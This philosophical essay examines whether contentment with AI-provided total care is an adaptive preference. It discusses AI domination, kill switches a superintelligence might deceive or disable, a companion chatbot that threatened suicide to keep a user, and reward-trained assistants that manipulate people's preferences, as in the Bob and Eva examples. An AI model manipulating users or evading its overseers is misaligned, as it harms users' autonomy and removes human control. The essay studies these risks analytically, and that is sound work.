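The Stoic defence has another limit when a person has come to want a service. Epictetus warns that whoever can give or withhold what we want is our master, and he advises wanting nothing "which depends on others". A woman who has stopped minding that she can't walk has followed this advice, because nobody can control her by promising or refusing her the use of her legs. A man who can't start the day until a system has planned it has also adapted, but he now wants something that a provider can take away. The Stoics would have advised him to enjoy the service while learning not to need it.

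### Kittay on ordinary dependence

Critics of the Stoic ideal of needing nobody include the care ethicist Eva Kittay, who argues in *Love's Labor* (1999) that dependence is a normal part of human life. Everyone needs constant care to survive infancy, and most people later go through illness or frail old age. Political philosophers tend to picture society as a group of independent adults, which leaves out these periods and the people, mostly women, who do the caring. Kittay's daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities and needs lifelong care, and Kittay insists that such a life can be rich in love and enjoyment.

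Dependence isn't a fault in itself. If it were, every childhood would be faulty, and so would Sesha's whole life. A critic of total care therefore can't object merely that the residents need help. The critic also can't assume that the goal is to make everyone self-sufficient, since nobody is.

But Kittay is writing mainly about dependence that nobody can avoid. Ben was a healthy adult who could run his own life, and he lost that ability because of the arrangement that now supports him. Her argument shows that he needn't be ashamed of needing help and that the town must not abandon him, but not that the town was right to let him lose his skills. Another of her main concerns, the burden on caregivers, largely disappears when an AI does the work.

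### How total care differs

The first difference is whether anybody could remove the limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* notes that almost all writers accept that both impairments and surroundings limit disabled people, though they disagree about how much each contributes. A woman with a spinal injury can't make her legs work, so she has good reason to stop longing to walk. She also can't climb the steps outside the library, but the city could build a ramp. She may be wise to stop fretting about the steps too, but the city, like the vineyard council, can't cite her calm as a reason to leave them there.

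In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon argues that a preference may be a reliable guide to a person's well-being but an unreliable guide to what other people owe her. A mother who goes hungry so that her children can eat may be right about what matters most to her and still be entitled to food. On this view, we can set a preference aside when deciding what someone is owed without calling her irrational. Ben's lost skills are more like the steps than the spinal injury, because training could probably restore many of them. His peace of mind therefore doesn't excuse the town from offering that training.

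It also matters who keeps the limit in place and whether they gain from it. Usually nobody keeps a woman paralysed so they can sell her care. But if the town's operators earn more for each resident who can't leave, they have a reason not to offer cooking lessons. Physiotherapists also earn money from people's needs, so that alone isn't suspicious. It becomes suspicious when the provider would lose money if the person recovered and also controls her chances of recovering.

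People who became disabled as adults have lived both with and without a disability, so their contentment is especially good evidence. People disabled from birth have experienced only one of these conditions, but the same is true of most of the people who pity them. Marsh observes that a hearing man is also guessing when he says he would be less happy if he had been born deaf. Chloe's visitors are guessing in the same way, since they have never lived under total care.

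A woman who can't escape her paralysis may still be able to dismiss an assistant, change agencies or move to another city. *Independent living, emotional well-being, and quality of life in people with disabilities* found that people who lived more independently also tended to report a better quality of life. Self-determination and satisfaction with their part in society statistically accounted for at least some of this connection. These are associations, and happier people may also feel more in control. Still, they suggest that people can depend heavily on help and live well while deciding how they are helped. The town's form of total care provides the help but takes over most of the decisions.

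Sesha can't compare her life with an independent one or leave it, but this is no reason to think that anyone has wronged her, because nobody could make either possible for her. The lack of an exit is a serious complaint mainly where somebody could provide one, as somebody could for most of the town's residents.

### Dev

Dev is the hardest case for anyone who thinks contentment with being cared for is a defect. He has lived both ways, he can leave, and his preference didn't come from a lack of other options. It therefore isn't adaptive by the ordinary definition, and it isn't adaptive by Khader's either, because it formed in good enough conditions. If he can also say what he misses about independence and what annoys him about the system, his appraisal passes the check that Ben's may fail.

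Dev can't tell exactly how much of his present happiness comes from the care, because his job and his friends have also changed since he lived alone. A critic might conclude that he is mistaken about the comparison. But people who have moved house or changed careers face the same difficulty, and we normally accept their judgment that the change was good for them.

Whether Dev is wasting his life by letting a system do what he could do himself depends on how he uses his time. If he spends it on his friends and his violin, he lives much like a pensioner with a good housekeeper, whom few people would call a failure. If he does nothing all day, he may be wasting his talents, but so might an idle man who cooks for himself. A philosopher who thinks that planning one's own days is essential to a good life can't dismiss Dev's contentment as a symptom, because he has tried planning his own. His contentment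 doesn't refute her view, but she would have to defend it against him.

The operators may still gain from his staying, and he may slowly become unable to leave. These are reasons to watch the operators and to keep his skills in use, but they don't make his present preference defective, and nobody has grounds to take the care away from him for his own good.

How much Dev's preference can justify is a separate question. Breakey argues that an adaptive preference can give a person good reasons to consent to what happens to her, but not good reasons for deciding what opportunities other people get. What is wise for someone in her position may be unwise for someone in another. The same applies to Dev's preference, which suits a man who found independence tiring. His consent is a good reason to let the system keep running his affairs, but it is irrelevant to the rule that kept Ana from opening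 a business and to whether the town should teach Chloe to cook.

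## Is life under a benevolent AI unfree even if people welcome it?

Dev's consent may be a good reason to let the system run his affairs today, but the system would still have the power to change how it runs them. Some political philosophers think this power would make him unfree even if the system never misused it and he never minded it. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin found a problem in a common definition of freedom, and their argument grew out of that problem.

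### The prisoner who stops wanting to leave

On this definition, a person is free if nobody stops her from doing what she wants. Suppose a prisoner wants to go home, but his door is locked. After some years he loses interest in going home and grows fond of his cell. Nobody is now stopping him from doing what he wants, so by this definition he has become free, although the door is still locked.

Berlin, who attributes the definition to Mill, says it "will not do", because anyone who can do very little of what she wishes could become free just by wishing for less. He compares this to a man with a wounded leg who cuts it off and trains himself to want nothing that requires a leg. Berlin grants that self-denial can bring serenity and spiritual strength, but he can't see how it enlarges anyone's liberty, and he calls it a sublime form of the doctrine of sour grapes. He is stricter here than Elster,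 whose charge that a preference isn't autonomous doesn't apply to a Stoic who knowingly gives up a desire. For Berlin, that Stoic is still no freer than before.

The definition looks even worse when someone else adapts a person's preferences. By that definition, a tyrant who conditions his subjects to embrace the life he has invented for them would be their liberator. Berlin accepts that these people would feel free, but he thinks the tyrant has created the opposite of political freedom.

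His remedy is to count the options a person has, including those she doesn't want. In later work he compared freedom to the number of doors open to someone, whether or not she walks through them.

### Winning over the warden

In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (*Ethics*, 2011), Philip Pettit argued that Berlin should have gone further. A prisoner who still wants to go home might flatter the warden until the warden grows fond of him and leaves the door unlocked. But the warden keeps the key, so the prisoner can walk out only while the warden goes on liking him. Pettit calls this ingratiation. He argues that if a prisoner can't free himself by adapting his wants to a locked door, he can't free himself by winning over the warden either.

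| View | Freedom requires that | Someone could get it cheaply by |
|---|---|---|
| The common definition | the doors you want to use are open | giving up the wish to use the others |
| Berlin | all the doors are open | winning over whoever can lock them |
| Pettit | all the doors are open, and nobody can lock them at will | neither method |

Unlike the other prisoner, the one who flatters the warden really can go home. Ian Carter and other defenders of freedom as non-interference count this as a gain in freedom, though how large a gain depends on how likely the warden is to lock the door again. If the chance is only 5%, they think the prisoner is nearly as free as if there were no warden. Pettit objects that this makes flattery a way of becoming free. The two sides disagree partly about whether freedom depends on what a person is likely to be able to do or on her standing in relation to people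 who have power over her.

Jonah Goldwater objects that Pettit's examples don't require a new conception of freedom, because people who seem unfree without interference do in fact suffer some interference. That is true of Ana, since a rule stopped her from opening a business, but less obviously true of a resident whom the system has never obstructed.

### The kind master

Pettit says the warden still dominates the prisoner. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that one person dominates another to the extent that they can arbitrarily interfere in certain choices the other is in a position to make. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master never beats him, lets him choose his work, and grants nearly every request. The slave may be fond of him, and may even have willingly sold himself into slavery. But the master still dominates him, because the master could sell him at any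 time.

Interference is arbitrary, in Pettit's sense, if nothing forces the person interfering to track the interests of those affected, as those people judge them. *Digital Domination* (2025) observes that domination and interference can therefore occur separately. A kind master dominates his slave even when he doesn't interfere, whereas Ulysses's crew interfere with him but don't dominate him, because they tied him to the mast on his own orders.

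In *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville predicted something much like total care, provided by a government. He imagined "an immense and tutelary power" standing above a crowd of similar and equal people. It would secure their comforts, foresee their needs, manage their main affairs, and guide their wills without breaking them. It would resemble a father's authority, except that it would try to keep people in childhood rather than prepare them for adulthood.

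Tocqueville thought this arrangement could survive alongside elections. People would console themselves for having guardians with the thought that they had chosen them. But he doubted that people who had given up managing their own affairs would choose their guardians well. His guardians were at least human officials, whom a sufficiently angry population could remove.

### Sparrow's argument

Nobody may be able to remove a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Many researchers who worry about such a system hope to make it "friendly", meaning that it would stay sympathetic to human interests. Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this wouldn't be enough. His argument has roughly these steps:

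1. One agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to track the other's interests.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in our choices, and could defeat our attempts to stop it.
3. If it is friendly, it will take account of our interests because it wants to, and nothing else will make it do so.
4. So even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
5. Anyone under domination is unfree.
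6. So a friendly superintelligence would make us unfree, which is a strong reason not to build one.

The third step is the most open to dispute. One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only when this was good for us, but Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. He thinks it would be better, but still insufficient, if the AI asked people what they want and then carried it out, as a civil service does for a parliament. A government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can check it when its reasons don't convince them. Their ultimate check is the ability to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow this AI.

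A harder objection is that engineers might guarantee that the AI never wants to harm us. Sparrow admits that this pushes intuitions about liberty to their limits, but he answers that we would still be at the AI's mercy because it could harm us if it wanted to. We would stay free only if its design made it unable to act against our interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. A fixed idea of our interests could also be mistaken, and the AI would then keep acting on the mistake.

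Sparrow also uses Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. He expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs pander to their owners. But the test works only if people accurately sense where they stand, which is doubtful when their wants have adapted. The town's residents might feel at ease with the system because they have never opposed it.

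### Luck's reply

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, and asks whether that would be so bad. He points out that Sparrow's argument seems to apply to God as well. A perfectly good God would still have the power to interfere in our choices, and we couldn't overthrow him or meet him as an equal. So if we should want nothing to dominate us, we should want God not to exist. Many people, including some who don't believe in God, would find that hard to accept.

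Luck rejects the assumption that we ought to want as much freedom as possible. He describes two futures in which luxury corrupts humanity, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comforts. In one, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can, and it stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, even though its AI dominates us. Luck concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", as free as we can be while leaving a well-motivated dominator able to interfere when that is right.

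He supports this with Anca Gheaus's view that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. He stresses that adults are not in the same position as children. He also doesn't claim that a friendly superintelligence would be good, and isn't confident that one would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

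The case of the two futures shows that freedom from all domination can't be an overriding value. But the AI in it uses its power to protect others from human beings. The residents of the imagined town threaten nobody, so the case doesn't justify giving the system power over whether Ana opens a business. The comparison with parents supports that power even less, because good parents raise their children to manage without them, while Tocqueville thought the mild despotism he described would keep people dependent.

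Luck's comparison with God doesn't address how we would know that the AI was good. Luck can stipulate that God is good, but engineers would have to find out whether their AI was, and they could be wrong. Wishing that a perfect ruler existed is also different from building a ruler that might be perfect. So Luck weakens Sparrow's conclusion that benevolent domination must be a disaster, but someone who accepts all of Luck's points could still have strong reasons not to build such an AI.

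### Checks that people could use

Recent work has turned to whether people could keep such a power in check. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares a governing superintelligence with an independent central bank. Legislators leave interest rates to the bank, but they understand enough of what it does to contest its decisions, and they occasionally change its mandate. If an AI dominates people because it is so much more capable than they are, redesigning the institutions around it may not help, because people might have a formal power to override the AI that they can't use in practice.

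The same is true of a less powerful system. Suppose the town council installs a switch that lets any resident turn the system off. Ben can reach the switch, but he can't feed himself or manage his money, so using it would hurt him far more than it would hurt the system. Residents also need a way to find out when the system has made a bad decision, and they won't have one if the system is their only source of information.

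The town could provide better checks by letting residents turn off one service at a time, use a rival supplier, or ask outside experts to examine a decision. Residents could also keep up enough skills to get through a month without help. If the system would lose its power when they used these checks, its domination over them would be slight. But residents would have to control the checks themselves, because if only the operators could shut the system down, the operators would dominate the residents instead.

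None of this would answer Sparrow's argument if the system were a superintelligence, because on his assumptions it could deceive the experts and keep the switch from working. His argument is therefore much stronger against handing everything to a superintelligence than against a town's reliance on a system people can replace.

### Checks that nobody wants to use

Suppose the checks on the system work, but the residents are so happy with it that they would never use them. Sparrow says a friendly AI that will never want to harm us still has the power to, because it could if it wanted to. By the same standard, residents who will never want to dismiss the system still have the power to dismiss it. Anyone who says the residents have lost their power but the AI has kept its own needs a reason for treating them differently.

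*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that when people never use their veto over an AI, it matters "whose work the idleness is". If Dev never objects because he has looked at what the system does and likes it, his veto is working as it should. But if the system has trained people like Eva never to object, it has in effect disabled their veto, even if the switch still works. The paper is responding to the thought that an unused veto must be working, which one might draw from Harry Frankfurt's argument that a person can be fully responsible for an act even if somebody stood ready to force him to do it, provided that nobody had to step in.

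It also matters whether people's satisfaction depends on how the system behaves. Residents who would object if the care became bad still have a check on the system, even if they never need it, but those who would be content whatever happened lack one and can deprive their neighbours of it too. Suppose a town of 1,000 can dismiss the system by majority vote, and 600 residents would never vote against it. The other 400 can't dismiss it however badly it treats them, so their votes no longer protect them.

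### The same complaint for all five residents

The objection that the AI dominates people doesn't depend on how they came to prefer total care. Critics who look at a preference's history have to ask whether Ana changed her mind because of the rule, when Ben's preference began, and whether Chloe's upbringing is suspect. But if the system can close the road out of town or cut a resident's food without answering to anyone, it dominates all three, whatever they want.

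The system dominates Dev too, although his preference passed every earlier test. He can leave, which reduces the system's power over him, and Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees. But if the system could stop him from leaving whenever it chose, he can leave only as long as it lets him. Eva's assistant has already used its power to change what she wants. If she could easily replace it, though, its power over her would be limited, and the complaint against it would be more about manipulation than domination.

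How well the residents live is largely a separate question. Suppose two towns have the same food, medicine, company and free time, and are run by equally kind systems, but only the first town's residents can dismiss their system. If nobody ever wants to, their days may be exactly alike. Pettit would say that only the first town is free, but on a hedonist's view its residents are no better off.

One reason people should be able to dismiss the system is that this protects them if it goes wrong. If a kind system had a 1% chance each year of turning against its residents, the chance of this happening within fifty years would be about 39%. *The Veto Variable* leaves open whether control has any value beyond this protection. Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. A parent whose sick child could get treatment only in the second town would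 probably be right to move there.

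## Do people come to prefer depending on AI?

Ben first loses the skills he would need outside the town, and then he comes to prefer staying. Nobody has yet lived under total care, so the evidence comes from people who use today's AI systems for part of their work or private lives. Most of it concerns the loss of skills.

### What would count as evidence

To show that Ben's preference is adaptive, we would need to find that his wants changed, that the change followed a loss of ability or options, and that it tended to reverse when he got them back. The reversal may take a while, so we can conclude very little if Ben still prefers care a week after relearning to cook.

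Baber's argument suggests that a survey should ask Ben whether he would want to live outside if he were as capable as he used to be. Otherwise, his answer could change as he loses his skills, even if his full ranking of the options stays the same.

People also rely on AI for reasons that have nothing to do with adaptation. Suppose a woman lets an AI plan all her meals.

| Explanation | Why she lets the AI do it | What we would expect if she could plan meals again |
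|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | She has forgotten how, though she would like to do it herself | She goes back to doing it |
| Habit | She no longer thinks about it | She carries on until something interrupts the routine |
| Attachment | She enjoys the AI's company | Little change |
| Convenience | She has always found planning meals a chore | Little change |
| Adaptation | She stopped wanting to plan meals because she couldn't | The wish tends to return, perhaps slowly |

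More than one of these can be true of the same person, and hardly any existing study was designed to separate them.

### Lost skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

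The researchers did not assign procedures at random. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that a seasonal effect or a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over as in younger people, but the link with AI remained when the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

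A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for patients' characteristics, the researchers found no significant difference between the inexperienced doctors' rates before and after AI. Six of the 13 doctors did worse after AI than before, five did better and two stayed about the same.

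The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, though their figures are also consistent with a small lasting loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after they stopped using AI were 0.93 times the odds before they started, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below that interval, so a permanent loss of that size looks unlikely, though the two studies counted slightly different things.

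Other evidence suggests that people can also lose everyday skills. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* describes a 2025 essay-writing experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues. Participants who relied on a language model remembered less of their own essays and showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and they continued to do worse when they later had to write unaided. The paper also cites research by Dahmani and Bohbot, who found that people who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way. This held both in a single comparison and over a three-year follow-up.

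These results make it plausible that Ben could lose skills, but they concern what people can do rather than what they prefer. A doctor who misses more adenomas without AI may be dismayed to learn it and start practising. The losses may also be easy to reverse, since people generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, as *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* accepts. But the Norwegian doctors went straight back to working unaided, whereas nothing in the town would make Ben start cooking again.

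### What people say about their own dependence

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly whether they felt dependent on them. The 74 who agreed typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, and were keener on using them in their daily lives. The researchers recruited participants through an online panel and a newsletter for interns, so the sample doesn't represent all young Americans.

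Many of the 74 described losing abilities, and they didn't sound content about it. A programmer had noticed their coding skills fading. Another person felt almost helpless without a chatbot, despite knowing logically that they could learn without one. Several doubted that they had the skills they once thought they had. Such discomfort precedes sour grapes in Elster's account, but it could just as well lead someone to start practising again. Because the researchers questioned people only once, we don't know what they did next.

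Their dependence also seems fairly mild. On existing scales of AI dependence, even these 74 mostly disagreed with the statements. The typical member strongly disagreed that losing access would be unbearable, which fits convenience better than craving. The programmer also said that pressure to work faster made hours of unaided effort hardly worthwhile. They may still be able to write code by hand, but working that slowly has become a worse option, so using AI may be their best choice.

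Surveys like this can miss people like Ben, because someone who has stopped minding that he can't manage alone, or has never noticed, may not describe himself as dependent. Milton and colleagues partly got round this by also asking participants about people they knew. Some described friends who consulted a chatbot about every decision or could hardly reply to a message without one. An observer can notice a loss that the person doesn't see, but may also mistake a harmless new habit for a loss.

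### Companions that are hard to leave

Attachment is the obvious explanation for why people keep using AI companions, which are chatbots used as friends or romantic partners. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared extracts from their chats. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

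If a user stays with a companion after a threat like that, her staying is poor evidence that she prefers to. She may be staying out of guilt or fear of what will happen. We can't tell from the study how common this is, because the researchers recruited through online communities and approached people who had already posted about their experiences.

In a much larger collection of Reddit posts, users also described guilt, obligation and grief, even though they knew the companion was artificial. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. Some posts described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult conversations, while others described companions taking the place of friends or schoolwork. The researchers had told the model to look especially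 for signs of dependence and distress, so the collection can show what such experiences are like but not how many teenagers have them.

People seem able to become attached to a chatbot without losing other options. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 companion users and then had 110 of them talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their impressions of the new chatbot began to converge with their impressions of their own companions. Nobody had closed off their other friendships. But they all already used AI companions, so they may have been unusually ready to see a chatbot as company. If Ben had grown fond of the town's system in this way, his preference would be more like that of a woman who enjoys her breakfast because she has had it for years than like the fox's.

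### Handing over decisions, and liking it

The largest study looks at conversations instead of asking people about themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, employs two of the four authors. Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

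A single conversation rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly counted conversations with the potential to disempower the user, such as those in which users asked Claude to judge whether they were good people or to make value-laden decisions for them. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

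Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with a hundred million daily conversations would have 76,000 such cases a day. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers also looked for reliance on the AI. In the most extreme cases, people consulted it before almost everything they did. One illustrative question is "should I shower or eat first".

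Under this definition, neither losing a skill nor deferring to someone is disempowering in itself. Sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars aren't disempowered if satellite navigation takes them where they want to go. Dev wouldn't count as disempowered either, as long as he understands his situation and the system acts on his values.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term preferences may conflict with people's longer-term interests, or that many people have a robust desire to defer. A thumbs-up shows that someone was pleased with a conversation, but not whether she used to prefer deciding for herself or would choose the same kind of help again a month later.

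Some people do not come to prefer depending on AI. The researchers found users who had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote for them, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". These users had let Claude write for them but still wanted to speak for themselves. Such signs appeared in only 0.018% of conversations, but many people who regret a message will never tell the chatbot.

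The rated conversations also suggest that worrying patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why. Different people may have started giving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. Even a real increase wouldn't show that any individual's preferences had changed, because the study doesn't follow people from one conversation to the next.

### Answers that change anyway

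A study that did follow individuals would face another difficulty, since people often give different answers to the same question. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (AAAI 2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. They repeated six choices twice in every session, for up to five sessions over two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

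Some of these people seemed to be answering partly at random. Others had started to consider fewer facts about the patients, which is a real change in how they decided, though not necessarily an improvement. The researchers conclude that an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection but ignore one that comes from tiredness, and that people's choices alone don't show what caused the change.

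Random changes in people's answers could mislead someone looking for adaptive preferences. Suppose we recruit 100 people who say they want to manage their own affairs, give them an AI assistant, and ask again after a year. If one answer in ten changes at random, 10 of them will appear to have adapted even if the assistant had no effect. This happens because we recruited only people who gave the same answer. If we include everybody, random changes should go in both directions about equally often, and adaptation should show up as more people moving towards AI care than away from it. The kidney choices were about strangers, so people's answers about how they themselves want to live may be more or less stable.

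### Preference inversion

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (June 2026) sets out a model that would connect Ben's two steps. Each time someone hands a task to an AI, she gets a little less practice at it, and over months or years her ability declines. This decline is separate from the passive state she may fall into during a long session, which she can end by turning off the AI and thinking for herself. Past what the paper calls the surrender threshold, doing without the AI becomes much harder. The end state is preference inversion, in which her dependence feels to her like a preference.

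By the paper's definition, a person is in this state only if she meets three conditions together:

- she prefers to go on delegating the task;
- she can no longer do it unaided to a set standard;
- she denies the loss or makes light of it.

A preference for depending on AI is rational delegation, in the paper's terms, if the person has kept the ability or knows what she has given up. Dev is a rational delegator. Ben is in preference inversion if he dismisses the loss of his skills. The young people who worried about their fading abilities are not in preference inversion, because they took the loss seriously. Chloe fits neither description well, since she never had the skills and so has no loss to deny.

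These conditions describe a person at one moment, not how the person came to meet them. A man might have always hated cooking, have forgotten how, and insist that he was never good at it. He would meet all three conditions, even though losing the skill didn't make him prefer having someone else cook. Even if researchers found thousands of people in preference inversion, they would still need to know what those people had wanted before.

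Researchers have yet to test the model's main prediction. Ordinary skill decay alone would make people steadily worse as they delegated more, whereas the model predicts that they will hold up fairly well and then decline sharply. Testing this would require tracking individuals, because an average can hide sudden drops. If three people each scored 90 on a test of unaided planning until their scores suddenly dropped to 50, one in month 4, one in month 8 and one in month 12, their average would fall from 90 to 77, then 63, then 50, which looks like a gradual decline. Finding sharp drops in individuals would support the idea of a threshold, but it would not show that people who had crossed it came to prefer depending on AI.

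### The case for doubt

Plato has Socrates warn in the *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful. People later had similar fears about printing, calculators and search engines, and human ability didn't collapse. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* argues that AI is different because it can take over judging what to do with an answer, while a calculator took over only the arithmetic. Nobody designed calculators to keep people using them for as long as possible. Unlike books, many AI systems also learn about their users as they go.

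The reply about design is convincing for the companions that Chen and Hiniker studied, but less so for an assistant used to fix a spreadsheet. The reply about judgment depends on how people use AI. About 40% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined were about software development, where most users probably still decided what they wanted to build. The paper acknowledges that the last difference disappears if a system remembers nothing about its users.

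People can also lose a skill and be right not to mind. Many adults who use calculators can't do long division on paper any more and have no wish to relearn it. If they also deny having lost anything, they meet the conditions for preference inversion, yet it would be silly to worry about them, because they value the time they save and most probably never liked long division.

People can prefer ease before they have lost any skill. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, which *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* cites, people had to engage with a problem themselves before or while they saw an AI's recommendation. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but they found this way of working more effortful and liked it less. Their dislike can't have come from losing a skill, because a single session is too short for that.

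In much of the other evidence, cause and effect could run the other way. People who already lack confidence may turn to chatbots more. Likewise, people with a poor sense of direction may rely more on satellite navigation, although the follow-up study makes that less likely to be the whole explanation.

### How plausible is Ben?

Ben's loss of skills is plausible. The Polish study suggests that even experts can get worse at a task within months. The Norwegian trial, though, is a good reason not to assume that experts will get worse or that any loss will last. It is also plausible that Ben likes being looked after, since people like being spared effort from the start. But no study has shown that anybody came to prefer dependence because they could no longer manage alone.

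For someone like Ben, the preference most likely came first. He enjoyed not having to cook or budget, let those skills go, and now finds leaving much more daunting than he once did. He could instead have longed to run his own life, lost the ability, and then stopped longing for it, but the young people who noticed their own losses sounded more worried than resigned.

This judgment is tentative because today's AI users get only partial help and still find out at work and in exams what they can't do. Under total care, Ben might not find out for decades.

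A direct test would have to separate the effect of losing a skill from the pleasure of being spared the work. Researchers could give 600 adults an assistant that can plan their meals, money and travel. A random half would leave all the planning to it, while the others would plan for themselves one day a week. Both groups would enjoy nearly the same convenience, but the first should lose more skill. Every three months for two years, the researchers would test how well people managed unaided and ask whether they would want to do their own planning if they were as good at it as when they started. They would repeat the question a few days later to measure how much the answers varied by chance.

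After two years, a random half of those who had handed over everything would take a course to restore their skills, and the rest would take an equally long course in something else. Six months after the courses, the researchers would ask them again whether they wanted to do their own planning. Suppose 60% of each original group wanted to at the start, and this fell to 35% among those who handed over everything and 55% among those who kept practising. If the figure then rose to 50% among those who regained their skills and stayed at 35% among those who took the other course, adaptation would be the best explanation. If it stayed at 35% after both courses, people had more probably grown used to being looked after, though some might need longer than six months to change their preference. If the figure had fallen equally in both original groups, losing the skills would not explain the fall.

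Regular practice might also remind people that they enjoy cooking, and the researchers could not fully separate that effect from the effect of keeping the skill. Dropouts would be a bigger problem. Hwang and colleagues kept only 76% of their participants for four weeks, and this study would last more than two years. The researchers would have to keep questioning people who quit. Those who disliked handing everything over would probably leave first, so the people who remained would look more contented than the whole group was.

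## What happens when an AI can change the preferences it is trained to satisfy?

Researchers running such a trial would have no stake in what people ended up wanting, but the developers of Eva's assistant did, because its training rewarded it for making her want more care. They need not have intended to manipulate her, because a system scored on how pleased someone is can raise its score either by giving them what they want or by making them easier to please.

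*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a formal model for studying when an AI can get more reward by changing a person's preferences. In its opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

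### Preferences that the AI can change

Engineers usually describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. It has a set of possible world states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. The system looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible over a number of steps called the horizon.

Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too, and call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$ and the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The AI's action $a_t$ can affect both the world and the person, according to the probabilities

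$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

A person's cognitive state includes anything that affects how she rates the AI's actions, such as her beliefs and moods. So if an assistant corrects one of her false beliefs and she changes her mind as a result, that may count as a change in her reward function under the model.

In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob initially values each step of conspiracy content at −100 and each step of being left alone at 10. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values more of it at +100 and being left alone at −100. If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step, converting him yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, while leaving him alone yields only 30. A system that maximizes this total will convert him, even though he objects at the start.

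Bob's case is normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best according to every reward function he could come to have. Never showing him the content is best under his original preferences, and always showing it is best under his later ones.

To judge whether a system influenced a person's preferences, Carroll and colleagues compare how they develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. By their definition, an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it makes the person's preferences develop differently from that baseline, even if the optimal policy changes them only as a side effect.

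### Eva's assistant in numbers

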